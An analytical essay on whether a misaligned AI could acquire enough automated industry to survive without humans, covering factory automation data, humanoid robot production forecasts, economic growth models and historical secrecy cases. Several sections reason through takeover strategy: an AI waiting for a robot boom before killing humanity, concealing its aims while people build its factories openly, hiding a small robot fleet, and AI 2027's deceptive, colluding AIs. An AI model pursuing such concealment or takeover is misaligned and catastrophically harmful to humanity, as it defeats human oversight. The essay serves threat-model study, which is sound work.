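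Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing's Changping district in 2024. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reported that no humans worked on its production lines. In October 2026, Business Today's *‘So much to learn from China!’* repeated Xiaomi's claim that the factory runs without production workers on the floor.

Foreign journalists first entered Xiaomi's Beijing factory in December 2025, according to Bernama, and later visitors found many workers there. *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) reports that about 220 people oversee one 310-metre line, inspecting phones and stepping in when something goes wrong. Workers also move finished phones to the packaging equipment and load components into the machines that build the circuit boards (Huy Duc, 2026, *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone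 in 6 seconds*). Others clean camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians respond to alarms from the control system (Schmidt, *Factory visit at Xiaomi*).

Xiaomi puts the line's automation rate at 81%. Schmidt compares it with a conventional line where about 450 people make 300 phones an hour. Xiaomi's 220 people make 600, which cuts the labour per phone by about 76%. But the figures come from the company, and Schmidt visited at Xiaomi's invitation and wasn't allowed to take photographs.

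The output figures are also inconsistent. At 600 phones an hour, a line running all year would make about 5.3 million, roughly half of the 10 million Xiaomi gives as the factory's annual capacity. Xiaomi also advertised one phone a second, but 10 million a year is one every 3.15 seconds, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. The factory has 11 lines, so the 220 workers are probably only part of its staff.

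More recently, in September 2026, Xiaomi claimed that its iBrain system adjusts the assembly settings itself and has cut the time needed to deal with faults from two hours to three minutes (Jin, 2026, *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее*). If a line stopped after every ten hours of work, this cut would raise the share of time it runs from about 83% to 99.5%. An AI with no human workers would also need to know how many of those three-minute repairs still required a technician.

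Xiaomi's car factory, also in Beijing, has more than 700 robots and produces a car every 76 seconds. The robots fully automate key processes such as large-scale die casting, according to *Xiaomi revolutionizes production with 76-sec car roll out* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2025) in the state-run China Daily. But when orders exceeded expectations in 2024, Xiaomi had to start double shifts, according to Domus' *Xiaomi’s impressive new EV up close in 10 photos* (2024). The factory therefore still needed workers to increase production.

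Reports of empty factories often describe them at night. *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), published by the Japanese-language site of the People's Daily (人民網日本語版), another state outlet, describes a 10 pm visit to a Chinese machining plant. Hardly anyone was there, while driverless carts took parts to more than ten large machine tools. If a day shift had prepared the work, one would expect the floor to be nearly empty at that hour.

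### Five million robots and a much larger workforce

Factories worldwide operated about 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. China installed 59% of the new ones. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed task at a fixed station.

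Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, so it shows how many people still work in manufacturing for each robot. The table gives the 2025 densities from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) and the number of employees per robot, calculated from those densities.

| Place | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
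|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Older robot density figures can mislead because the International Federation of Robotics has since switched to updated employment data, as its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) explains. Evertiq's *Global robot density in factories have doubled in seven years* gives 470 for China in 2023, but the federation's figure for 2024 was only 166, evidently because the new data counted many more workers.

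Robot density is also a poor measure of how much work machines do. It leaves out conveyors, automatic machine tools and most chipmaking equipment, and one robot may do the work of several people or of none. But even South Korea has about nine manufacturing employees for each robot, so its industry as a whole is very far from running without staff.

### Staff along an AI's supply chain

The table gives rough staff figures for single sites along the chain. The figures come from companies, governments and industry groups, and some are forecasts made before a site opened.

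| Link | Example | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fab | TSMC's first three planned fabs in Arizona | About 6,000, or 2,000 per fab |
| Mine | Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri iron ore mine in Australia | About 600 |
| Nuclear power | A typical US plant | 500–800 |
| Gas power | A modern plant | A few dozen |
| Data centre | Meta's planned 2-gigawatt site in Louisiana | About 500, or one per four megawatts |

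These numbers don't directly show how many robots an AI would need. Covering one post around the clock takes four or five employees, but would take only one robot if it could work continuously. Some staff, such as security guards and accountants, do work that an AI would no longer need. But the figures leave out visiting contractors and the suppliers who make spare parts.

**Chip plants** have automated the movement of wafers almost completely. Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of up to 25 wafers between machines, and software routes each box. Most of the staff maintain the machines or study why chips fail. For example, etching leaves residue inside a machine's vacuum chamber, so technicians must open the chamber, clean it and replace worn parts. Toolmakers such as ASML also send their own engineers, who don't appear in the chipmaker's headcount. TSMC had more than 76,000 employees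 at the end of 2023, although that total includes researchers and office staff.

Robots have begun to help with this maintenance. In December 2024 Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, introduced Dextro, a mobile robot arm that can tighten bolts, fit replacement parts and clean a chamber. It makes some of the hardest manual work in a fab more precise, but a technician or engineer still guides it, and Lam designed it for particular machines.

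**Mines** can automate driving and still need people for maintenance. Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks in Western Australia since 2008 and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Its Gudai-Darri mine, which opened in 2022, also has automated drills and trains. People at the mine still service the trucks, repair crushers and conveyors, and change tyres that are almost four metres across. Gudai-Darri is one of the most automated mines in the world, so its staffing is a poor guide to that of older or smaller mines. Some of the world's tin, which chipmakers need for solder, comes from mines where people dig with hand tools.

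**Power stations and grids** already have many unstaffed sites. Operators control many hydroelectric stations, wind farms and solar farms remotely, as well as the switches in most substations, but crews still travel to the sites to make repairs. The United States alone has more than 100,000 people who install and repair power lines. Nuclear plants need far more staff on site than gas plants, but gas plants also depend on people elsewhere to keep their pipelines running.

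**Data centres** need few people for the power they use. At Meta's ratio, the 150-megawatt site considered earlier would need about 38 people, though a smaller site would probably need more per megawatt because it still has to staff every shift. Robots have moved storage tapes for decades, partly because the cartridges all have the same shape. Technicians still do most replacements of failed accelerators, although robots have fitted memory cards and fans in recent demonstrations.

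Servers can run for years with nobody touching them if their surroundings are good enough. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen and put the tube on the seabed off Orkney. After two years, six had failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. Microsoft suggested that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into equipment had helped. But the tube got its electricity from the shore, and people maintained that supply.

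### Why 95% automation is different from 100%

Suppose a production line jams once a week and a worker takes half an hour to clear it. The line runs without help for 99.7% of the week, but if the worker dies, it stops permanently at the next jam.

The tasks that remain are also harder to automate than the average task. Companies usually automate frequent, uniform work first because a machine built for it soon pays for itself. That leaves faults, maintenance and rare events, which differ each time. A plant that has removed 95% of its labour may therefore be much less than 95% of the way to running without people.

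The problem grows when several plants depend on each other. If each of *N* plants runs for an average of *M* days before it needs a person, and the faults are independent and equally likely on any day, the first call for help anywhere in the chain comes after an average of

*M*/*N* days.

If a chain depends on 20 plants that each run for an average of 30 days before stopping, the whole chain would average a day and a half before its first stoppage. The chance that all 20 plants run for a week without stopping is about 1%. For the whole chain to average a year, each plant would have to average 20 years. Stocks of wafers, fuel or parts would delay the effect of a stoppage on other plants, but they would run out if nothing could repair the fault.

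A successful month-long run can also miss events that happen less than once a month, such as an annual inspection or the failure of a bearing that lasts five years. An AI could learn about rare faults faster by working at many plants before it attacked humanity. A fault that occurs once every ten years at one plant would occur about once every five weeks across 100 similar plants. But the AI would get useful practice only if its robots made the repairs. If it only diagnosed the fault for a human technician, it would not learn whether a robot could reach the broken part.

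Swapping whole modules, as Binder suggests, would make some of these repairs easier. But it uses more spare parts, so it suits a company with suppliers better than an AI without them.

### Lee's complements and Cotra's general-purpose robots

Lee expects specialised machines and people to remain complements for a long time, meaning that each makes the other more useful. In his debate with Cotra, he argues that for most factory tasks a simpler robot is already cheaper, more durable and easier to repair than a humanoid. It can do 90% of the task if a person puts the box of parts beside it. Companies would then automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and expand the whole system. Production could grow enormously without people ever becoming unnecessary.

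Lee also doubts that anyone can predict when the remaining gap will close. He recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of driving situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would handle 99.99%. That meant cutting the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and it proved very hard to predict how long that would take.

Current sales are consistent with his account. Buyers bought about 7,000 humanoid robots for industrial and professional use in 2025, compared with 603,000 industrial robots, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Many of the humanoids went to buyers who wanted to collect training data, and carmakers testing them typically had fewer than ten each.

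Cotra agrees that specialised machines may automate much of the work, but she expects broadly trained general-purpose robots to do the remaining tasks. She compares factory machines to early arithmetic and chess programs, each of which did only one thing. Self-driving cars are more general because they handle a wide range of situations, but they can only drive.

General-purpose robots could make rare tasks cheaper to automate. No company would build a special machine for a jam that takes ten minutes a day to clear, but if a robot already loads parts nearby, the company might only have to teach it one more job. The same robot could do dozens of these small jobs. This is probably the best reason to think that commercial automation might reach the last few per cent. However, robots that still fail at a fifth or more of unfamiliar household tasks would leave many jams uncleared.

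Even then, a company would have no commercial reason to remove its last technician if the technician cost less than a reliable replacement. Lee therefore treats humanoids as a test of his view. If robotics advances quickly but companies still make few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people remain essential. If humanoids can take over a growing share of jobs, he thinks automation could reach 100% after a decade or so.

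## How fast could a robot workforce be built?

Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, tried to estimate how quickly production of humanoid robots could grow from about 16,000 in 2025 if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and buyers wanted almost unlimited numbers of them. They looked at how fast robot production is growing now, how fast other industries have grown in emergencies, and which parts would run short first.

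### Counting the humanoids

Production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. Denain and Rivière think this pace is probably anomalous, because doubling output is much easier from a few hundred than from 500,000, and because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They put more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, whose output doubled every ten months and reached about 81,000 in 2025. Output of industrial robot arms, a more established product, took about eight years to double.

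Estimates of the 2025 total vary. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Denain and Rivière's figure. The research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). A Chinese trade alliance cited by CNMRA counted about 20,000 from Chinese companies alone.

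The gap between estimates has widened in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and forecasts more than 50,000 for the full year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 and 60,000 for the same periods. But China's industry ministry expects Chinese production alone to exceed 100,000 this year, according to 高 (2026), in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*. Some of the difference may come from counting robots built instead of robots shipped. That can't explain all of it, because Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report that puts Chinese shipments alone above 40,000 in the first half.

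On Counterpoint's figures, humanoid robot output is roughly tripling this year, doubling about every seven months. More than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13% went into manufacturing. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (IT之家, 2026) reports that makers shipped as many humanoids in the third quarter as in all of 2025, but that most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, while factories and warehouses were still running trials. This growth is therefore weak evidence of how many robots factories would buy.

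### What a wartime effort could achieve

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how a sudden surge in demand might affect production. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Western production of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year. In the cases they consider most comparable to robots, the emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

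They then imagine demand surging at the end of 2027, when they suppose the world makes 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Wartime acceleration would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, and after three years output would reach roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

Building the factories would delay a robot workforce. A new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and usually 10 to 12, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

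### Where the gears run out

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes billions of cameras, batteries and bearings, but far fewer precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that lowers the motor's speed and increases its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, a humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal ones for joints such as the elbows. Suppliers make about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, which would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any.

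The time *t* that output takes to rise from *P*₀ to *P* is

*t* = *D* · log₂(*P*/*P*₀),

where *D* is the doubling time. Going from 16,000 to 10 million takes about 9.3 doublings, and output reaches the reducer limit after about five.

| Doubling time | Time to 500,000 a year | Time to 10 million a year with no parts limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 9 months | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
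| 12 months | 5.0 years | 9.3 years |

The limit will rise, because reducers are much easier to make than chips and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to at least double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. If that pace continued, the six-month curve would hit the limit at the end of 2028, at about a million humanoids a year. Output could then grow only as fast as the supply of reducers, and would reach 10 million a year in about 2035 instead of 2030. They consider a 10-fold to 30-fold increase in the supply of reducers plausible if demand surges.

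Allowing for both factories and gears, they conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, three years after the surge. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates are much higher than forecasts that assume ordinary demand. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), for example, projects a little over 510,000 shipments by 2030.

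Tesla's plans are closer to the surge scenario. The company shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It started producing its Optimus robot in California in October 2026, and Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is about a million a year, twice what today's supply of reducers could support in Denain and Rivière's design. Optimus may need more gears than that design, because it has about 50 actuators in each hand. Tesla must also debug some 10,000 parts and production details, and it faces limits on the supply of rare-earth magnets from China, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

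### How fast a machine economy could copy itself

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build more robots. Binder starts from that possibility and asks how fast a whole economy could grow if machines did all the work. He uses von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate an economy can grow when it reinvests everything it makes.

Suppose there is only one product, machinery, and 100 tonnes of it can make 70 tonnes more in a year. If 10 of those 70 tonnes replace worn-out machines, the other 60 add to the stock. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months, if new machines start work immediately.

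In a real economy each industry needs the products of many others, so the calculation has to balance them all:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists every industry's output. *Ax* is the materials and energy the industries use up, *Dx* is the replacements for worn equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment needed to expand at rate *g*. The input-output tables and related government data supply *A*, *B* and *D*. The fastest possible growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. Vienneau (2014) explains in *Even if workers could live on air* that this maximum is finite even if labour costs nothing, because machines still take time to make more machines.

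*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if robots and computing replaced workers and factories kept their present hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.56 a year, doubling every 1.2 years. If plants ran around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance, it would double in under 11 months. Construction delays and costlier mining and energy would bring the doubling time back to 1.2 years. Robots account for only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery make up more than a third, so cheaper robots would hardly speed up growth.

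Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix of industries, so the first years would go into building the industries that make equipment. Binder measures overall progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

| Conditions after full automation | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
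|---|---|---|
| Present running hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Running around the clock | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Around the clock, with half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

In the around-the-clock case without delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that the early part of this path broadly matches Denain and Rivière's estimates.

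Growth could be faster than this, since factories without people don't need offices, canteens or vehicles with cabs. It could be slower if a single industry delayed the rest. One LessWrong reader thought it "super plausible" that advanced chips would be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but admitted he hadn't investigated in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. A chip shortage would matter more to an AI than to most investors, because the AI runs on those chips.

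Economists disagree about how much faster automation would make the economy grow. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" in production would restrain explosive growth. Binder accepts that slow growth may be the right forecast, but says that forecasting it amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen.

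### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, divides the industrial expansion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robot factories then take over the physical work, and eventually nanotechnology replaces the factories.

Forethought uses two methods to estimate the initial doubling time for the robot stage, and both give about a year. The first starts from US factories, which each year produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought shortens to a year or less because AI could manage the factories better. The second assumes that a $100,000 humanoid robot does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to pay for new factories,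 which cost more to build quickly. Forethought therefore lengthens this estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about one because AI would replace expensive human planning.

Forethought and Binder reach similar estimates, but these aren't independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Forethought's main text says that doubling might take "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with an estimate of a few years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

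### Lee's delivery robots and driverless cars

Lee's evidence is that Starship's delivery robots and Waymo's cars spread slowly even after they worked. Starship's robot is a simple box on wheels, and the company has grown a great deal since Lee wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere, but they are still not a common sight. Waymo still needs factories and permission from regulators before it can replace most taxis.

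Both companies grew under ordinary demand, so their growth doesn't show how fast production could rise if every factory wanted robots at once. But if robots need frequent repairs, as Lee fears, that demand might not appear. Cotra asked him whether one should extrapolate from a clear trend of yearly doubling. Lee agreed that production and costs become predictable once mass manufacturing has begun, but he did not think the same was true of repairs. Tesla seems to have a similar problem, since Musk hopes to fix Optimus's remaining reliability and service life issues by the end of 2027.

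Lee forecasts that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a capable prototype to 100 million or more robots, which still allows for rapid growth. Even if humanoid output doubled every year from its 2025 level and no robot wore out, the total would not reach 100 million until 2037, 12 years later. Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten. Much of this disagreement is about when a capable, durable prototype will exist.

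Fast growth can also hide poor durability. If output doubles every year and each robot lasts two years, two-thirds of the working robots are less than a year old, so losses hardly slow the growth of the workforce. If production then stopped, a third of the robots would wear out within a year and the rest the year after.

### People build the first factories

All these timetables rely on people at the start. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion throughout. Forethought counts human help as one reason robots might multiply faster in practice than in its calculation. Binder's model starts with almost no robots, so people would have to keep the mines, power stations and factories running while manufacturers built the robots. He thinks factories might even hire more people during the boom.

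An AI that killed everyone in the first year after the surge in demand that Denain and Rivière describe would be left with mostly unfinished factories. If it waited until the fourth year of Binder's expansion, it might have 20 million robots, but they would have to take over every job people were still doing. The yearly doubling could continue without people only if machines already ran every industry the growth depended on. Otherwise the AI would have to fill the gaps with whatever was left, including salvage, and neither Binder's calculation nor Forethought's covers how long that would take.

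An AI would gain a lot by waiting during such a boom. If the number of robots doubled every year, an AI that delayed its attack by three years would have eight times as many, and people would have done much of the work of building them.

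## Could an AI gain that capacity without being noticed?

An AI probably couldn't hide an industry large enough to keep it running. But it might hide a few thousand robots, or its plans for an industry that people had built openly. People could know that a robot factory exists and still be wrong about what it is for or who controls it.

Optimists mostly argue that people would notice that such an industry existed. AI Impacts, for example, expects people to notice an AI practising chipmaking. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* reaches gloomier conclusions, but it also expects people to see a conventional robot industry and attack it before it is finished. It says that hiding an industry as large as the world economy "could be difficult" even for an AI that secretly ruled a country.

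Pessimists' arguments usually depend on an AI hiding its purpose or its control of factories, rather than the factories themselves. A publicly advertised robot factory would be as useful to a hostile AI as a secret one, if the AI could take control of it.

### What a factory gives away

Factories use electricity and give off heat, which infrared cameras on satellites can detect. Builders have to clear land, and lorries have to bring in materials. Suppliers know what they have sold, and the staff go home and talk.

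How much these signs reveal depends on who is looking. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge for the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build an atomic bomb. The engineer who ran the project's district office later claimed that Oak Ridge had used a seventh of all the electricity generated in the country. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the records and found that its share peaked at about 0.9% in August 1945, when it drew an average of 269 megawatts. That would barely have shown in national statistics. But the site could draw up to 310 megawatts, about an eighth of the regional utility's capacity, so the utility's engineers could not have missed it.

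A load of that size would attract less attention today. Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana would use more than seven times as much, and another large one would not be surprising. Governments also collect more information about which data centres exist than about what they are used for. In the European Union, operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts must report their energy use every year, but not what the computers are doing.

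Chip plants would be the hardest part of an AI's supply chain to hide. ASML's engineers service its lithography machines, so the company knows where they are. Only a few companies make the older machines that could print cruder chips.

People are a risk to any secret. Suppose each of *n* people who know it has a probability *p* of exposing it in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that it lasts *t* years is about

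e^(−*pnt*).

If *p* were one in 10,000, a secret known to 100 people would have a 97% chance of lasting three years. With 2,000 people, roughly the permanent staff of one large fab, the chance would be 55%. With 75,000 it would be practically zero. The value of *p* is invented, but the calculation shows why a plant's purpose could be easier to hide than its existence. Thousands of workers may know that the plant exists when only a few dozen know what it is for.

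### What secret programmes managed to hide

The Manhattan Project hid its purpose much better than its existence. The army bought about 60,000 acres of farmland for Oak Ridge, where more than 75,000 people lived by 1945, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. Nobody nearby could have overlooked a new city, but the project told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs.

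Even so, information often leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes an official history that counted more than 1,500 leak investigations, most of them apparently into careless talk. In 1943, several clergymen in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

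The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) says security officials succeeded in keeping the Manhattan Project secret from Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies got into Los Alamos and several other sites. Within days of Britain's 1941 decision to begin research on a bomb, an informant told the Soviet Union about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Soviet spies also learned of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did.

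The Manhattan Project became harder to keep secret as it grew. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that new contracts, factories and tens of thousands of workers weakened security, and that the project's leaders assumed their enemies would find out sooner or later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also accepted some people whose backgrounds worried his security officers, because "speed of accomplishment was paramount". An AI trying to build an industry before a rival appeared would face the same choice between speed and secrecy.

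The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for much longer. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the programme ran for nearly two decades in violation of a treaty. Besides five military sites, it used nearly 50 institutes and production plants that appeared to do civilian work. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Other countries learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

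In 1974 the defence ministry offered one of the defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat laboratory to run, with an unlimited budget and permission to recruit 400 scientists. Officially they were developing vaccines and protecting crops, and he realised the laboratory's real purpose only once it was working, according to The Guardian (2001). Biological laboratories are much smaller than steelworks or chip plants, and they can look the same whether they make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet case is therefore better evidence that a programme's purpose can be hidden than that a robot industry can be.

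Secret uranium enrichment plants have usually come to light sooner. An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002, before it had enriched any uranium. The United States, Britain and France exposed a second Iranian plant, at Fordow, in September 2009, more than two years before it began enrichment. But North Korea finished a plant in secret at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that satellites had photographed for decades. Analysts didn't know what was inside the building until November 2010, when North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

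This history leaves out any programme that is still secret, so it may make secrecy look harder than it is. But the known programmes all belonged to states with their own territory, police and secrecy laws. An AI inside a company would have none of these unless it first gained control of a government.

A misaligned AI would also have an advantage in keeping its purpose secret. People knew what the Manhattan Project and the Soviet laboratories were for, and some of them became spies or defectors. The AI wouldn't need to tell anyone why it wanted a factory. If it told no one, nobody could betray its purpose, however many people worked there. The closest thing to a defector would be another AI that noticed something wrong.

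### Ten thousand hidden humanoids

Suppose an AI tried to have 10,000 humanoids built in secret within a year. The table compares what this would require with the production figures and factory sizes that Denain and Rivière give.

| Item | Needed for 10,000 humanoids | Comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished humanoids | 10,000 | About 16,000 made in 2025 | 63% |
| Planetary reducers | 60,000 | About 3 million made a year | 2% |
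| Cycloidal reducers | 40,000 | About 2 million made a year | 2% |
| Assembly space | About 110,000 square feet | Ford's 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant | 4% |

The robots would be much easier to notice than their gear reducers. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped an estimated 5,168 humanoids in 2025, according to BTW Media, so the secret fleet would be nearly twice that number. An extra 2% of demand for reducers could look like ordinary growth.

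Public statistics might not reveal even humanoid robots. BTW Media puts worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, while *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026) reports that makers produced more than 20,000. Some of that gap must come from counting shipments instead of production, and it isn't evidence that anyone has hidden robots. But estimates that differ by about 7,000 can't rule out a hidden fleet of several thousand.

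The people who made the robots would know much more than the statisticians. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people in a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory. At the same ratio, the secret fleet's factory would need about 800 workers. Those workers would know they were building robots, though they might not know who the real customer was.

A fleet of 10,000 humanoid robots will become less conspicuous as the industry grows. It would be about a fifth of the 50,000 that Counterpoint Research forecasts for 2026. If factories made a million robots a month, as they do in the scenario *AI 2027*, they would make 10,000 in about seven hours.

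However, a fleet that small couldn't run the present supply chain. If each robot worked around the clock at a human pace, 10,000 robots could cover the hours of roughly 45,000 employees. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee guessed that even a society where an AI made all the big decisions would need tens of millions of people to carry them out. The fleet could replace less than half a per cent of even 10 million people. An AI with a hidden fleet would therefore need a way to rebuild industry from a small start. If it needed millions of robots before the strike, it would have no hope of hiding them.

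### Why the AI might not have to hide its factories

Companies and governments have their own reasons to build automated industry. Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and equipment suppliers to race to automate because it would make their production faster and cheaper. She adds that AI companies could try to take over any part of the supply chain that moved too slowly. To gain the capacity to run its own industry, a misaligned AI might only need to do its job well and conceal its aims.

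Binder adds a security motive. If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. He thinks regulation would slow the build-up but that stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories could move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, they would still have to persuade every other country, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes" to the robots.

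This is a strong reply to the claim that an AI would have to build its industry in secret. But the AI would still need the industry, and would have to wait for people to build it. Binder's boom also starts only once AI reaches human level. Before then, an AI that wanted to survive without people would have no ready-made robot economy to rely on. Cotra points out that a model that tried to take over the world in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for.

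### The order of events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes how an AI could build industrial capacity openly while hiding its aims. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, the American company OpenBrain develops Agent-4, an AI that secretly works against the company. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China's leading AI is also misaligned.

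| Date in the scenario | What people know | What the AIs conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Tests suggest that Agent-4 is deceiving its makers, and a whistleblower tells the press | The suspicions are correct |
| End of 2027 | Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice and gains more autonomy | It is working for Agent-4 |
| 2028 | Both countries build special economic zones for robot factories, which make a million robots a month by December | The AIs running the zones have agreed to help each other against humanity |
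| 2029 | One jointly designed AI replaces the rival systems under international monitoring | The new AI inherits both systems' misaligned goals |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills humanity | |

In the summary of *AI 2027*, the AI kills everyone "once a sufficient number of robots have been built". Agent-5 might have been able to seize power in late 2027, but it holds back because people could still have switched it off. Its successor waits unusually long because more power makes success more certain. *AI 2027* therefore fits the optimists' view that an AI that wants a future should have its own industry before it kills humanity.

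People also build much of that industry. High pay draws workers into the zones, where Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Nobody has to hide the factories, because governments want the weapons and investors want the profits.

Seeing an AI's industry grow helps only if people can still stop it, and in *AI 2027* humans lose control before the robot boom starts. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The factories are visible for more than two years after that, but by then AIs have captured the institutions that would have to respond.

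People in the scenario do notice that something is wrong with Agent-4. A committee of company and government officials hears the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because the evidence is uncertain and acting on it could lose the lead to China, which is only two months behind. In this scenario, then, whether an AI could hide its factories matters less than whether people would act on incomplete evidence about its aims.

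The story is one possible scenario, and its writers explored many others. They compare guessing the strategy of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story's order of events also depends on superintelligence arriving before large numbers of robots. If robots spread while AI was still roughly as capable as people, governments would see the new industry while they could still regulate it, restrict it or switch it off.

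### What open building gives defenders

The construction itself would give people years of warning, on Binder's timetable as well as on Lee's slower one. But they could learn from it only that AI might soon survive without them, not that an AI wanted them dead. Most people would see the construction as an economic boom.

People might also miss the moment when the danger began. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep a sector going with no people. She thinks it will be hard to tell when AI research reaches this point, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that were barely adequate. The same is true of power stations and chip plants, because an owner with good technicians has no reason to send them home for a year to test whether the machines can manage without them. An AI could therefore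 gain the capacity to survive without people and go unnoticed even if it hid nothing, and it might be as unsure as its owners whether it had that capacity.

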